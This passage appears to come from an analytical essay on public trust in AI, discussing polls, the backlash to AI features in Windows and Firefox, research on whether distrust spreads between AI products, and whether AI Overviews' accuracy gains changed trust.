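Quinnipiac came closest to testing whether accuracy would be enough for people to trust AI. It asked what they would prefer if AI were proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Only 3% would rely on the AI alone, 14% on the human alone and 81% on both. Quinnipiac's Brian O'Neill interprets this as a lack of trust in AI, but preferring both doesn't necessarily show distrust, since two readers can catch each other's mistakes. The 14% are better evidence of distrust, because they would rely on the less accurate reader alone.

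None of these questions included creators' rights as an answer, so the surveys don't measure how many people object to AI because companies train it on the work of artists and writers or use it to replace them. Some of the Steam reviewers refused to recommend games for these reasons, but people who review games are a small and unusual part of the public.

### AI that arrives by default

Some people object to how companies add AI to their software. In November 2025, Pavan Davuluri, who runs Windows at Microsoft, wrote on X that Windows was "evolving into an agentic OS", an operating system in which AI carries out tasks for its user. Most of the replies were hostile. Davuluri later acknowledged that commenters were asking for reliability, performance and ease of use. They were talking about Windows itself, so they may have objected less to errors in the AI than to Microsoft working on AI before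 fixing other problems.

A similar argument broke out over Firefox a month later. Mozilla's new head, Anthony Enzor-DeMeo, announced that Firefox would become "a modern AI browser". Many users had picked Firefox to avoid the large technology companies, and they complained. Mozilla promised an off switch, and in February 2026 it added a single setting that blocks all of the browser's generative AI features, including any added later.

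That setting goes further than most. Google Search, for example, still has no permanent switch for AI Overviews. Mozilla has a stronger reason than Microsoft or Google to offer one, because Firefox users can move to another browser in minutes, while leaving Windows or Google Search is harder.

An off switch addresses the complaint about consent but doesn't make the feature more accurate. It could still affect trust in the company. Under Lee and See's distinction between performance and purpose, a person who believes Microsoft added a button to promote its own AI has a reason to distrust Microsoft even if the button works perfectly.

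Angry replies don't show how common this view is, because people who don't mind a feature seldom write to its maker. The surveys don't show it either. In Quinnipiac's poll, 76% of Americans said businesses weren't doing enough to be transparent about their use of AI, but a company can be open about a feature and still switch it on without asking. The share of users who turn a feature off would be better evidence, though it would miss people who dislike the feature but never look for the setting.

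### Whether distrust spreads between products

An error in one AI product could make people distrust others. The best evidence comes from experiments on government services. In the 2023 paper *Algorithmic Transference*, Chiara Longoni, Luca Cian and Ellie Kyung told people about a failure by either an algorithm or a person, then asked about another algorithm or another person doing similar work. People generalised more from the algorithm's failure than from the person's. The researchers attribute this to people seeing AI systems as more alike than humans.

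Judging one AI feature by another's errors is sometimes reasonable. Two apps may run on the same OpenAI model, in which case an error in one is evidence about the other. It is less reasonable when one app uses a small model on a phone and the other uses a large model with web search. Most users can't tell which case applies, because apps seldom display the model's name.

In the experiments, people had little information except the news of a failure. Someone who has used a spelling checker for years has their own experience of it and may not care that a search summary was wrong. The Reuters Institute's figures show that people trust ChatGPT more than Copilot. This might be because they judge each product separately, or because fewer people know Copilot.

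A good test of whether one product's failure lowers trust in others would measure trust in several products before and after a widely reported failure, such as Apple's false headlines. None of the surveys described here did this. Trust in institutions doesn't always carry over to AI, either. Lucau and colleagues note that 67% of Danes tend to trust their parliament, compared with 25% of Romanians, but Danes don't trust AI more than Romanians do.

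### Whether better accuracy has raised trust

Americans' trust in information from AI barely changed between April 2025 and March 2026, although the share of correct AI Overviews in Oumi's tests rose from 85% to 91% in that time. The Danish trust index also stayed flat from 2023 to 2025, while models improved enormously. But the share of Danes with a positive attitude toward AI overall rose from 37% in 2024 to 46% in 2026, according to a survey by the consulting firm PwC that Lucau and colleagues cite. That increase may reflect usefulness or familiarity as much as accuracy.

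Most people probably haven't noticed the improvement in Overviews. Someone who reads ten a week and notices a third of the errors would notice one about every two weeks at the old error rate of 15%, and one about every three weeks at the new rate of 9%. Few people would detect that change without keeping a record, and Google doesn't publish an error rate.

The comparison is also weak because Quinnipiac's poll, in March 2026, came only a month after Oumi's second test, which left people little time to react, and because it asked about all AI rather than Overviews. Flat trust therefore doesn't show that people ignore accuracy. When Jones and colleagues told students the correct answer after each round, the students adjusted how much they relied on the model.

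Readers who checked an Overview against its linked pages may have found less reason to trust it in February than in October, because the pages fully supported a smaller share of the correct answers.
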